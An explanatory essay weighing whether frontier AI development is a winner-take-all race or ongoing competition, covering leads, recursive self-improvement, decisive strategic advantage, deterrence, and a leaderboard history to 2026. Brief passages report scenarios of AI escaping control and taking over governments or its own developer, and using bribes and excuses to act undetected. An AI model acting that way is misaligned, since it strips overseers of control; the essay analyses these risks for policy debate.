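# Is frontier AI development a race with one winner or a continuing competition for market share?

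## What is the disagreement about?

Frontier AI development is the effort to build AI models more capable than any that exist. A handful of companies do this, most of them American or Chinese, and they spend billions of dollars a year trying to get or stay ahead of one another. The people who run these companies and the people who study the competition disagree about whether it is a race with one winner or a continuing competition for market share.

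On one view, frontier AI development is a race with a finish line, a level of capability after which no rival can ever overtake the first developer to reach it. The usual candidates are AGI and superintelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the economically valuable intellectual work that people do, so that one system could replace an accountant, a programmer and a patent lawyer. Some definitions require it to do every task a human can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field, including physics, military strategy and negotiation. A race with such a finish line is winner-take-all, meaning that the first developer to reach it gets the whole prize and the others get nothing, as when two inventors race for a single patent.

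The other view is that AI is a fast-moving but otherwise ordinary industry. Developers overtake one another, customers switch between them, and this year's leader may be third next year.

History has contests of both kinds. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to put a person on the Moon, and the race ended when the Americans did it in July 1969. No comparable event has ended the competition among chipmakers. Intel made the world's most advanced chips for decades, then Taiwan's TSMC passed it, and the two still compete.

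### The developers and their business

Three companies lead in December 2026: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, which makes Gemini. The next two are xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, and Meta, which owns Facebook. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists all four as publishers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest of these models. Claude and GPT, by contrast, run only on computers that their developers or the developers' partners control.

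A frontier developer is a company whose best models are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Anthropic clearly qualifies, but whether Moonshot does depends on how large a gap the definition allows.

A developer makes a model by training a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable parameters, to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. The developer then trains the network further, on tasks with checkable results and on judgments of its answers, until it is useful as an assistant or as an agent that works alone. This training runs on specialized chips in data centers that the developer often rents. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models and $2.4 billion on running existing ones for customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear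 it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

AI developers earn money from usage fees, subscriptions and, at some companies, advertising. About 80% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to how much they use, and the company sells no advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). OpenAI's revenue is roughly half business and half consumer. About 1.2 billion people use its products each week, and nearly 100 million of them pay (孙, 2026, *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*). The Straits Times put third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI (2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). These two figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share in some of those channels (凤凰网,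 2026, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*).

Rivals in this industry also supply one another and sell one another's products. Nolan (2026) found in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it for users. The three companies also rent computing power to Anthropic. Kahn adds that many of Anthropic's customers may cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Such terms make it easy for customers to multihome, which means buying from several suppliers at once and moving work between them. For example, a software firm might send its hard programming jobs to Claude and its bulk translation to a cheap Kimi model.

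### What a lead is, and how it grows or shrinks

A developer's lead can be measured in two ways, and confusing them causes a good deal of misunderstanding. The capability gap is the difference between leader and follower at one moment, on some measure of ability. The time lag is the number of months the follower takes to reach the leader's current capability.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives an example of both a capability gap and a time lag. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368 on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a gap of 31 points. An earlier Claude model had reached 337 some 93 days before, so the lag was about three months. This lag is the time since the leader had the follower's current score. The time Moonshot, Kimi's developer, will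 need to reach 368 can't be known until it does. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also reports both measures, with open models five points behind closed ones on one index and about 4.4 months behind by an estimate based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

The gap in points can grow while the lag in months stays the same. Suppose a follower trails the leader by three months. If the leader gains 10 points a month, the gap is 30 points. If the leader speeds up to 30 points a month and the follower stays three months behind, the gap grows to 90 points. Observers can then correctly describe the same lead as steady or runaway, depending on which measure they use.

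Diffusion, the spread of methods and abilities from the developer that had them first to others, makes a lead harder to keep. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), gives this example and also describes distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax trained models on Claude's outputs, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

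Recursive self-improvement could help the leading developer stay ahead. In this process, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's stock-market prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company puts this process at the core of its business plan, calls it "closing the loop," and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to get there.

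### Four claims inside the winner-take-all view

The belief that AI development will have one winner bundles together four claims, and the evidence for each is different.

1. There is a threshold. At some level of capability the contest changes in kind, and more is at stake than a better product.
2. Someone will cross it clearly first. "Clearly" means with enough time in hand to use the advantage before the next developer arrives.
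3. The lead then widens, or at least holds. Diffusion does not wear it away.
4. The lead gives lasting, exclusive power. Its holder can do something with it that shuts the others out for good.

The winner-take-all view requires all four claims to be true. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance, which is still high enough that a government or a rival company could hardly ignore it.

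Arbel and Tokson deny all of these claims. They argue that the Moon race had a clear finish, whereas military AI is a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no threshold or endpoint. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (July 2025) makes a related argument, that anyone could understand the objective of beating Hitler to the bomb, but no two companies or experts define "smart" the same way. That lack of agreement shows that nobody can identify a threshold in advance, but one could still exist.

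Arbel and Tokson argue against the idea that one developer will clearly arrive first. They observe that developers trade places on the leaderboards every month, and that a breakthrough helps competitors by showing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept quiet about the method. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model.

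They also doubt that a lead would widen. For that to happen, recursive self-improvement would have to bring exponential returns, and in most technologies returns diminish. Hardware and electricity would become the bottlenecks, and rivals would catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. This argument depends mainly on diminishing returns, because if returns held steady, a developer that started three months late would stay three months behind, and the capability gap would grow.

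Arbel and Tokson argue that a state could secure lasting power only by permanently disabling its competitor, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or credibly threatening to annihilate it. They concede that the strategic advantages of superintelligence could be enormous. Their main point is that winning in this sense would mean a war of domination, which few people have in mind when they talk of winning a race.

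Most skeptics don't need to go that far, because rejecting one claim is enough. A skeptic can expect a dramatic threshold but think three companies will cross it within a few weeks of one another. Another can expect one company to stay ahead for decades without ever becoming more than very rich.

A lead might become permanent even without a threshold. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) uses the title phrase for a state of the economy in which feedback widens a leader's advantage until the follower cannot restore the balance. For example, a leader's AI might raise its income, the income might buy data centers faster than the follower can build them, and the AI in those data centers might raise income again. The advantage would grow gradually, with no single day on which the leader won. Showing that no threshold exists therefore refutes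 the winner-take-all view as people usually state it, but does not rule out lasting dominance.

### Outcomes between the extremes

Between a single permanent winner and an open market in which nobody stays ahead lie at least four other outcomes.

- A stable oligopoly. A few developers share the market for years, and the cost of computing keeps newcomers out. Whether newcomers do stay out is open to doubt. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, wrote in August 2026 that competition for customers had spread beyond the "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" as open-weight models improved. They also report a fear that these cheaper models will turn AI models into a commodity on which no developer can earn much of a margin.
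- A market where one firm takes most. Google has handled the great majority of the world's web searches for two decades. Other search engines exist, customers could switch in seconds, and few do.
- A long competition that ends late in a finish line. Developers swap places for years, and then one of them crosses a threshold. Until that happens, the record looks exactly like the record of a contest with no end, so a history of short leads cannot by itself rule this outcome out.
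- Dominance by one country with several firms. American developers, say, might all stay well ahead of every foreign rival while none of them beats the others.

These can also combine. If the United States dominated the world and three American companies shared the AI market, those companies would still be competing for market share, but the Chinese government would consider the race over.

### Profit and power, companies and states

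A company that took the entire market for AI would have a commercial monopoly. It could raise prices and buy up its competitors or drive them out of business, but it would still pay taxes and obey courts, and a government could break it up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a different kind of lead, one "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination." An actor would have such an advantage if it could disable every other country's nuclear weapons and AI projects before anyone could respond.

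Sytsma's decisive economic advantage falls between the two. It is a capacity for dominance that comes from unequal resources, whether or not anyone intends to use it. In a companion post, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma adds that the report's model tracks income gaps, not military or geopolitical power. An argument that one side will become a hundred times richer therefore needs a further step to show that it would dominate the world.

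The strongest statements of the winner-take-all view concern states. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that states could be driven into an all-out race by the expectation that the first to reach AGI will gain an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". They regard such a race as a serious danger to the United States. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further, claiming that the winner's monopoly would last almost forever and that losing would be fatal. It argues that although nobody in a normal market builds a product with a 50% chance of exploding, Washington and Beijing might do so if each feared that the other would build it first.

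None of this automatically applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, which operate under one government, recruit from the same pool of researchers, rent from some of the same cloud providers and have no armies. Evidence about competition between the companies is also a poor guide to competition between countries. If customers move freely between Claude and GPT, that is a good reason to doubt that either company will dominate the market, but almost no reason to think that the United States could not gain a military advantage over China. Conversely, one company might sell nearly all the world's AI while foreign governments preserved the military balance by stealing copies of its models.

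Officials' views on this question already affect what they would do. RAND ran a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the advice depended on how each participant defined AGI. Those who thought it would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual processes.

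## Why might AI development have a finish line?

An early argument for a finish line comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*).

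Good's reasoning implies a last invention, but it doesn't show that the first laboratory to build it would win. A second laboratory that builds its own ultraintelligent machine a month later may get everything the first one got. The argument that an intelligence explosion would be a finish line also needed an explanation of why a month's lead would matter.

### One project against the rest of the world

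The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, argued about this in 2008 on the blog they then shared. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over a long period and no single moment when the change happened. He also did not expect one project to do everything for itself. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 2008) suggested that even in a highly automated economy, different groups might specialize in different steps of production and supply one another.

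Yudkowsky expected the change to be very fast, and he compared it to reinvesting the income from bonds. An investor who holds a fixed number of bonds accumulates income linearly, y = mt. If the investor spends the income on more bonds, growth follows dy/dt = my, whose solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would similarly use its intelligence to increase its intelligence. Yudkowsky thought this process would either fizzle out, because each improvement led to too little further improvement, or keep accelerating. Steady growth would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that.

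Fast growth could still be shared, so he also had to explain why it would happen in one place. He argued that AIs with different designs can't easily trade what they have learned. Two programs store their concepts of an apple in different ways, and a change to one program's code is no use to a program with different code. It would therefore be easier for an AI to improve itself than to sell the improvement, and a single system would get far ahead of everyone else.

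In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written in 2011 after a live debate between the two, Hanson said their disagreement was about whether there are powerful, undiscovered insights into the architecture of thought. If there are, a team that finds one might build an AI that finds the next before all other teams combined. Hanson thought such insights were rare. He argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that AI had mostly succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. Yudkowsky cited humanity's dominance over chimpanzees as evidence that big architectural gains exist. Hanson replied that humans came to dominate by accumulating knowledge through language and culture, which required no great leap in brain design.

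Today's AI partly supports each of them. Language models are general, as Yudkowsky expected, and the same model can work on both chemistry and law. But developers achieved this largely by training on more data with more chips, and what one model learns has turned out to be quite easy to transfer to another. Distillation transfers abilities through ordinary text between models of different designs, even when rivals own them, which badly weakens the argument from incompatible minds. Yudkowsky also wrote that smooth progress driven by human researchers would count somewhat against his view, and AI has progressed roughly that way for years. His bolder prediction, that an AI could not keep improving smoothly once it had passed the smartest humans, is still unresolved.

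Hanson had a separate worry about the talk of winners. In a post with the title *Total Tech Wars* he pointed out that people can see any important technology as a fight to the finish, and that if enough of them do, they get one. Someone who says AI is different owes an argument that does not depend on this effect. Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing three kinds of technological landscape:

- Smooth. Even if nobody shares discoveries, nobody takes everything.
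- Steep. If participants hoard their discoveries, one of them pulls ahead through compound growth and dominates. If they share, the leader contributes only a small part of the progress and can't dominate.
- Cliffs. Even if everyone shares, somebody eventually makes a discovery that brings the option of taking over the world. Or somebody leaves the pact, goes on reading what the others publish, and keeps its own results private.

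Belief in a race can create one only where the landscape is steep but has no cliffs. Yudkowsky put nanotechnology in that category, but he thought AI had cliffs. Arbel and Tokson warn that governments may create an AI race by believing in it. They have to assume that AI has no cliffs, because a cliff would exist whatever governments believed.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the best-known version of the argument for a finish line. The argument depends on how long the leading project takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and how far behind the next project is. If the transition takes days and the next project is months behind, the leader will finish before the next project starts. The leader could then gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. If the transition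 takes decades, many projects will go through it at the same time.

### Would gradual progress prevent it?

Many researchers expect a "soft takeoff," in which AI transforms the world as the Industrial Revolution did but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects contributing. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that even in a soft takeoff, one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

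Kokotajlo restates the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. During the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of all others in technology could plausibly have conquered the world. Steam-powered ironclads made the great wooden fleets obsolete in far less time than that. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a 30-year lead shrinks to between about four months and three years, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. The leader then only needs to keep its lead for the few years of the takeoff. Kokotajlo thought it had a reasonable chance of doing so, because a company can guard its ideas better than a whole economy can, and because a known leader attracts talent and investment.

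The 2021 review withdraws the claim about keeping the lead, because Kokotajlo had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the world produces 10 relevant ideas a year, and a project three years ahead has 30 ideas that nobody else has. If progress then speeds up to 100 ideas a year, those 30 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. To be three years ahead again, the project would need 300 private ideas, which would have been a 30-year lead at the old pace.

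A project could reach the finish line if its own discoveries drove its acceleration. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, while the gap in time stays at three seconds. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks sharply.

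So gradual progress makes a single winner less likely, to the extent that many parties produce it. Kokotajlo guesses that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. When a reader asked whether military advantage might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, he answered "Maybe." If it does, the leader in the windy case is still slowly extending its lead.

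Kokotajlo was responding to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects gradual change. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and easily win a war, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a corporation taking over the US government through lobbying and activism enhanced by its technology, "and maybe some skullduggery," rather than fighting it. This would probably happen after the AIs the corporation built had taken over the corporation itself.

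Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) was reportedly influential among US policymakers. Its central claim, as quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), is that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world is at stake. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) is a scenario in which an American company automates its own AI research with a Chinese rival some months behind. It predicts such a race but does not recommend it.

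### The argument step by step

Taken together, these texts supply the reasoning behind the four claims of the winner-take-all view. It has six premises.

1. Developers can build AI that does AI research at least as well as the best people do.
2. Such AI speeds up research so much that the leader gains a great deal of capability before the next developer arrives.
3. Most of that gain stays with the leader, because rivals can't copy, buy or steal it fast enough.
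4. A large enough gap in AI capability lets the leader overpower rivals who resist.
5. The people who built the AI control it.
6. They use their power to stop anyone from catching up later.

It follows that nobody can ever overtake the first developer to get there.

The first premise is the least controversial. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of the participants gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But a tenfold speed-up shared by every developer would not put any of them ahead, so the premise about speed depends on the premise about keeping the gains private.

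A finish line requires both a winner-take-all technology and a developer's decision to use it, and people tend to leave out the decision. Yudkowsky defines a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give somebody the *option* of becoming a singleton, and he says this leaves open whether anybody takes it. A developer that declined would have only a long lead, which could run out.

Governments that argue for racing often make two further assumptions, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify as the beliefs that national security depends on who wins and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. These are reasons for a government to hurry if there is a finish line, but they are not evidence that there is one.

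### From better AI to power over others

In the usual account of how AI capability turns into power, AGI automates most labor, huge numbers of AIs working together speed up economic growth and technological progress, and technological superiority becomes military superiority. More specific proposals fall into five groups with very different requirements.

Economic growth, in which revenue from AI pays for more AI, is probably the slowest route. A country that started with a quarter of world output and doubled its economy every year would have nine-tenths of the total in just under five years if other economies didn't grow. If they began doubling one year later, its share would rise to 40% and stop there. So the leader would need growth far beyond anything in history, and it would have to keep the AI behind that growth to itself for years while other governments watched. It would also need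 power plants, mines and robots, which take time to build however capable the AI designing them is.

Cyber operations could work much faster. A leader might break into its rivals' computers and ruin their training runs, or introduce small faults that waste their researchers' time. To do this, it would have to beat defenders whose AI was only slightly worse and reach every important copy of the rivals' work, including offline backups. Nobody knows yet whether advanced AI will help attackers or defenders more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that very few cyberattacks have had a large effect so far, even in wars involving states with leading cyber capabilities.

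A third possibility is new weapons, or defenses good enough to make old weapons useless. A state that wanted to dominate a nuclear rival would have to find its missile submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down nearly every warhead in flight. It would also have to manufacture and deploy whatever its AI designed. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, studied earlier general-purpose technologies and judged it rather unlikely that AI advances would quickly produce military dominance. On this view, military strength comes mainly from large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Secrecy would be another difficulty. Hanson argued in 2008 that an AI would find it harder to build military equipment undetected if production were spread over many places. Yudkowsky replied that an AI even halfway to superhuman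 social skill could come up with excuses and bribes.

Persuasion is the natural way for a company to try to win the race, because it needs no factories. But the company would have to convince the people who hold authority, and they act on the timetable of elections, courts and committees. Its competitors would have persuasive AI too. Success seems much more plausible at home than abroad. An American developer might come to dominate the US government's thinking about AI, but the Chinese leadership probably wouldn't let that developer's model advise it.

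The least demanding route is to block rivals' research. The leader then doesn't have to rule anybody, only to stop others from building comparable AI, whether through sabotage, control of the chip supply, or laws that keep competitors out. Kokotajlo notes in his review that large companies with a technological lead often lobby for such laws already. Making the block permanent is harder, because developers can reach a given capability with less hardware as algorithms and chips improve. A leader that begins by watching a few giant data centers would eventually have to watch ordinary ones as well.

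A company that tried any of this would first have to deal with its own government. In a comment from the 2008 debate that Hanson quotes, Carl Shulman said that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would probably nationalize a private firm on the verge of such power. If Shulman is right, a company could win the race, but its government would take control of the resulting power.

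### How far ahead is far enough?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is a mistake to compare superintelligence with the world as it is today, as believers in a finish line often do, because the leader's rivals will have advanced AI as well. Suppose AI capability comes in numbered levels. The racing view seems to assume that at some level N the leader can dominate everybody below, including a rival at level N − 1. But AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 and have little advantage over a rival at level 29. The leader's advantage would then depend on the distance between the two, and no particular level would be the finish line.

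The best reply is that a fast enough intelligence explosion would turn a short delay into a large gap in capability. If each level of capability takes six months to reach, a developer three months behind trails by half a level. If each takes a week, the same developer trails by 13 levels, nearly the gap in the example. Whether progress could ever be that fast depends on how AI speeds up AI research and whether the gains diminish.

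Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume an intelligence explosion for the sake of argument but still doubt that it would produce a winner. Faster, less cautious development makes people more likely to lose control of their AI, and then no country or company would hold the advantage. They also expect theft to shorten leads. On a five-level security scale, where level five means being able to hold off the most capable states, people generally place AI companies at two or three. If a spy agency copied the leader's model when it had reached level 29, it would erase a 13-level lead overnight, provided its country had the chips and expertise to use the model.

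A single new ability, such as a reliable way of finding submarines, could also be enough to win if it mattered more than the ten improvements before it. That is Yudkowsky's cliff again, and nobody can rule it out in advance. Still, in ordinary technology a one-step lead usually brings only a small advantage. That objection seems to me the most damaging one to the popular picture of the race, in which the first company to announce AGI has won.

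### Would winning mean conquest?

Arbel and Tokson dispute the final premise, that the winner shuts everyone else out for good. Weapons have always spread from the country that developed them to others able to build them, so a new one brings only a temporary advantage. They therefore think only force could settle the contest permanently, and even a state that wrecked its rival's AI research would have to keep monitoring that rival. They add that a government that means this by "winning" should say so openly.

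Hanson had made a similar charge against Yudkowsky in 2008. Yudkowsky replied that a winner-take-all technology need not involve combat and that a singleton need not be a tyrant. A federated world government with its own military, for example, would count as a singleton. A leader with superintelligence might also make surrender easier to accept by offering its rivals wealth and safety in return for an agreement never to build their own. Hanson still objected that if everything is at stake, it doesn't matter much whether the winner shoots its rivals or starves them.

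The contest could conceivably end peacefully, a possibility Arbel and Tokson do not allow for. But even under a generous settlement, the loser would give up its independence. A government that foresaw this would have strong reasons to act before the leader finished.

### Nuclear weapons and sabotage

The threatened government might already have nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems, like those of the United States and Russia, are not on networks that an AI could easily attack. Rendall and colleagues report the worry that AI might find an adversary's submarines and mobile launchers, or enable a missile defense that stops every missile. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who answers that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

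Nuclear deterrence is a good reason to doubt sudden conquest, but a weaker reason to doubt slower forms of dominance. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but it would struggle to do so over a rival's rapid economic growth or suspected tampering with its own data centers. A patient leader could avoid ever giving its rival a clear reason to launch a nuclear attack.

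Fear could do harm even if the deterrent were perfectly secure. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two of them may disagree about who is ahead, and both may expect to win a war. Rendall and colleagues warn that unfounded fears of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

The government that is behind could attack the leader's AI project without resorting to nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states rely on this threat, which they named mutually assured AI malfunction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the proposal, no state would try to build superintelligence because each would expect covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and as a last resort missile strikes on its data centers.

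The proposal treats the finish line as a real possibility. States would sabotage one another because they believed that the first to reach it could dominate the rest. That sabotage is a reason to think that nobody would be allowed to reach it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the threat of attack would hold for long. Developers may harden their projects against hackers and saboteurs, which would leave missiles as the only option. The threat also depends on governments agreeing that racing ahead is dangerous enough to provoke an attack, and one that doesn't realize this may start a war by accident. Algorithms and chips also keep improving, so attacks on large data centers would delay AI but not stop it.

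Sabotage works best against a large, visible project that takes years. It would do least against a leader whose AI improved its own software over a few weeks, which is also the case where a decisive advantage is most likely. Companies can't use sabotage, such as bombing data centers, against each other. OpenAI would have to turn to the courts or the government to stop Anthropic.

### Many AIs instead of one

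If the leader fails to turn its advantage into a win quickly, there will probably be many powerful AIs. Yudkowsky, trying to state Hanson's position in the 2008 debate, described a large population of AIs with different specialties that trade knowledge and skills. In this account, the AIs improve very quickly as a group, though none could do so alone, and trade spreads the benefits to existing companies and people.

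Such a world might be hard to dominate because the weaker parties can combine. A leader strong enough to beat any one rival may lose to five of them together, and each of the five can see that the leader will dominate them if they don't cooperate. They could pool their chips and models and refuse to sell the leader what it needs.

However, they would have to do this faster than the leader grew, while sharing their most valuable secrets with partners they distrust and keeping those secrets from the leader. Alliances among states have often managed something similar over years, but nobody knows whether they could do it in weeks. An alliance that succeeded might also be in a position to dominate.

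Yudkowsky disliked the prospect of many AIs, arguing that parties able to attack one another would waste enormous resources on defense and deterrence. That may be a reason to want a singleton, but it does not make one more likely.

### A finish line without a human winner

The arguments so far assume that the people who build the AI control it, the condition Good attached to his prediction in 1965. If they don't, there may still be a finish line, but the AI would win instead of its developers. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with superintelligence might place itself above all others, and that a superintelligence that escaped control might do so instead. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the AIs take over from both the American and Chinese governments.

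*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the AI race to several cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each determined to get its horse inside before its enemies do. Every horse may contain fantastic treasure or enemy agents. No city can tell from the others' efforts whether it should bring its own horse in.

Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. If chess champions play chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, they are playing chess, but the event isn't a chess tournament and their strategy is a mistake. Similarly, AI developers may be racing even though the rewards do not favor the fastest. The distinction matters because people cite the race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on agreements with rivals they assume are unstoppable.

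Her argument does not establish how likely AI systems are to be dangerous, and a developer that could inspect its systems well would have less to fear. Another objection is that the harm from a rival's AI may spread beyond the rival. If a rival is going to build dangerous AI anyway, holding back protects a developer from its own mistakes but not from the rival's.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine this choice with a simple game between two states. The table shows one state's payoffs, first as supporters of racing see them and then after the two philosophers' corrections. Higher numbers are better, and only their order is meant to matter.

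| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after the corrections | 3 | 1 |

Under the payoffs that supporters of racing assign, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing from 2 to 1 when both states race, because of the added risk of catastrophe, and from 4 to 3 when only one does, because even the winner may not get a decisive strategic advantage. With these lower payoffs, two states that trust each other to hold back have no reason to race.

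Even with the corrected numbers, racing has the same payoff as holding back if the rival holds back and a higher payoff if the rival races, so a government unsure of its rival would keep racing. The case for restraint therefore depends on changing what the rival does, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state which holds back makes its rival substantially less likely to race. They leave open the possibility that losing control of AI would be worse than losing to the rival. The payoff when both race could then fall below 0, and racing would be a mistake even against a rival that was certain to race.

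## How close together have the leading developers been?

A finish line would produce a winner only if one developer crossed it well before the next. Nobody can measure that gap in advance, but since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outsiders have tracked which company has the best available model. Their records show how long a lead usually lasts.

### Keeping score

Most AI tests separate the leading models only for a short time, because early models fail nearly every question and a year or two later the best ones answer nearly all of them. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, addresses this problem by combining many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits a statistical model in which every AI model has an ability and every test has a difficulty. A model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability passes the test's difficulty. Two models with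 no tests in common can still be compared if a chain of other models with shared tests connects them. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

Very small differences on this scale are weak evidence that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower in October. They give it only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same rounded score of 169.

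Preference leaderboards, by contrast, rank models by people's votes. On LMArena, the best known, a visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its chance of winning a vote is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 64% for a 100-point lead and just over 51% for a 10-point lead. Voters reward pleasant writing as well as correctness, and many of their requests are too easy to show which of the strongest models is better.

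Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, draws on these votes. Its 2025 edition found that the gap between the top two models' ratings shrank from 4.9% in 2023 to 0.7% in 2024. With ratings near 1,400, 0.7% is about ten points, so voters comparing the two models preferred the higher-rated one only slightly more than half the time.

### Who led, and for how long

Epoch keeps separate lists of record scores for reasoning models, such as o1, and for older, non-reasoning models. The table merges the two lists into one sequence of record holders. From September 2026 on, the scores come from Epoch's bulletins. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October, after more test results had come in, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put them at 169 and 166.

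| Company in front | From | For how long | What ended the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4) | March 14, 2023 | 352 days | Claude 3 Opus, by 0.3 points |
| Anthropic (Claude 3 Opus) | February 29, 2024 | 40 days | GPT-4 Turbo, by 1.1 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o) | April 9, 2024 | 72 days | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 1.2 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | June 20, 2024 | 84 days | o1-mini, by 6.6 |
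| OpenAI (o1-mini, o1) | September 12, 2024 | 200 days | Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 2.0 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | March 31, 2025 | 16 days | o3, by 2.4 |
| OpenAI (o3 to GPT-5 Pro) | April 16, 2025 | 216 days | Gemini 3 Pro, by 2.8 |
| Google (Gemini 3 Pro) | November 18, 2025 | 23 days | GPT-5.2 Pro, by 2.0 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro) | December 11, 2025 | 180 days | Claude Fable 5, by 0.8 |
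| Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) | June 9, 2026 | about 3 months | GPT-6 Astra, by 2 |
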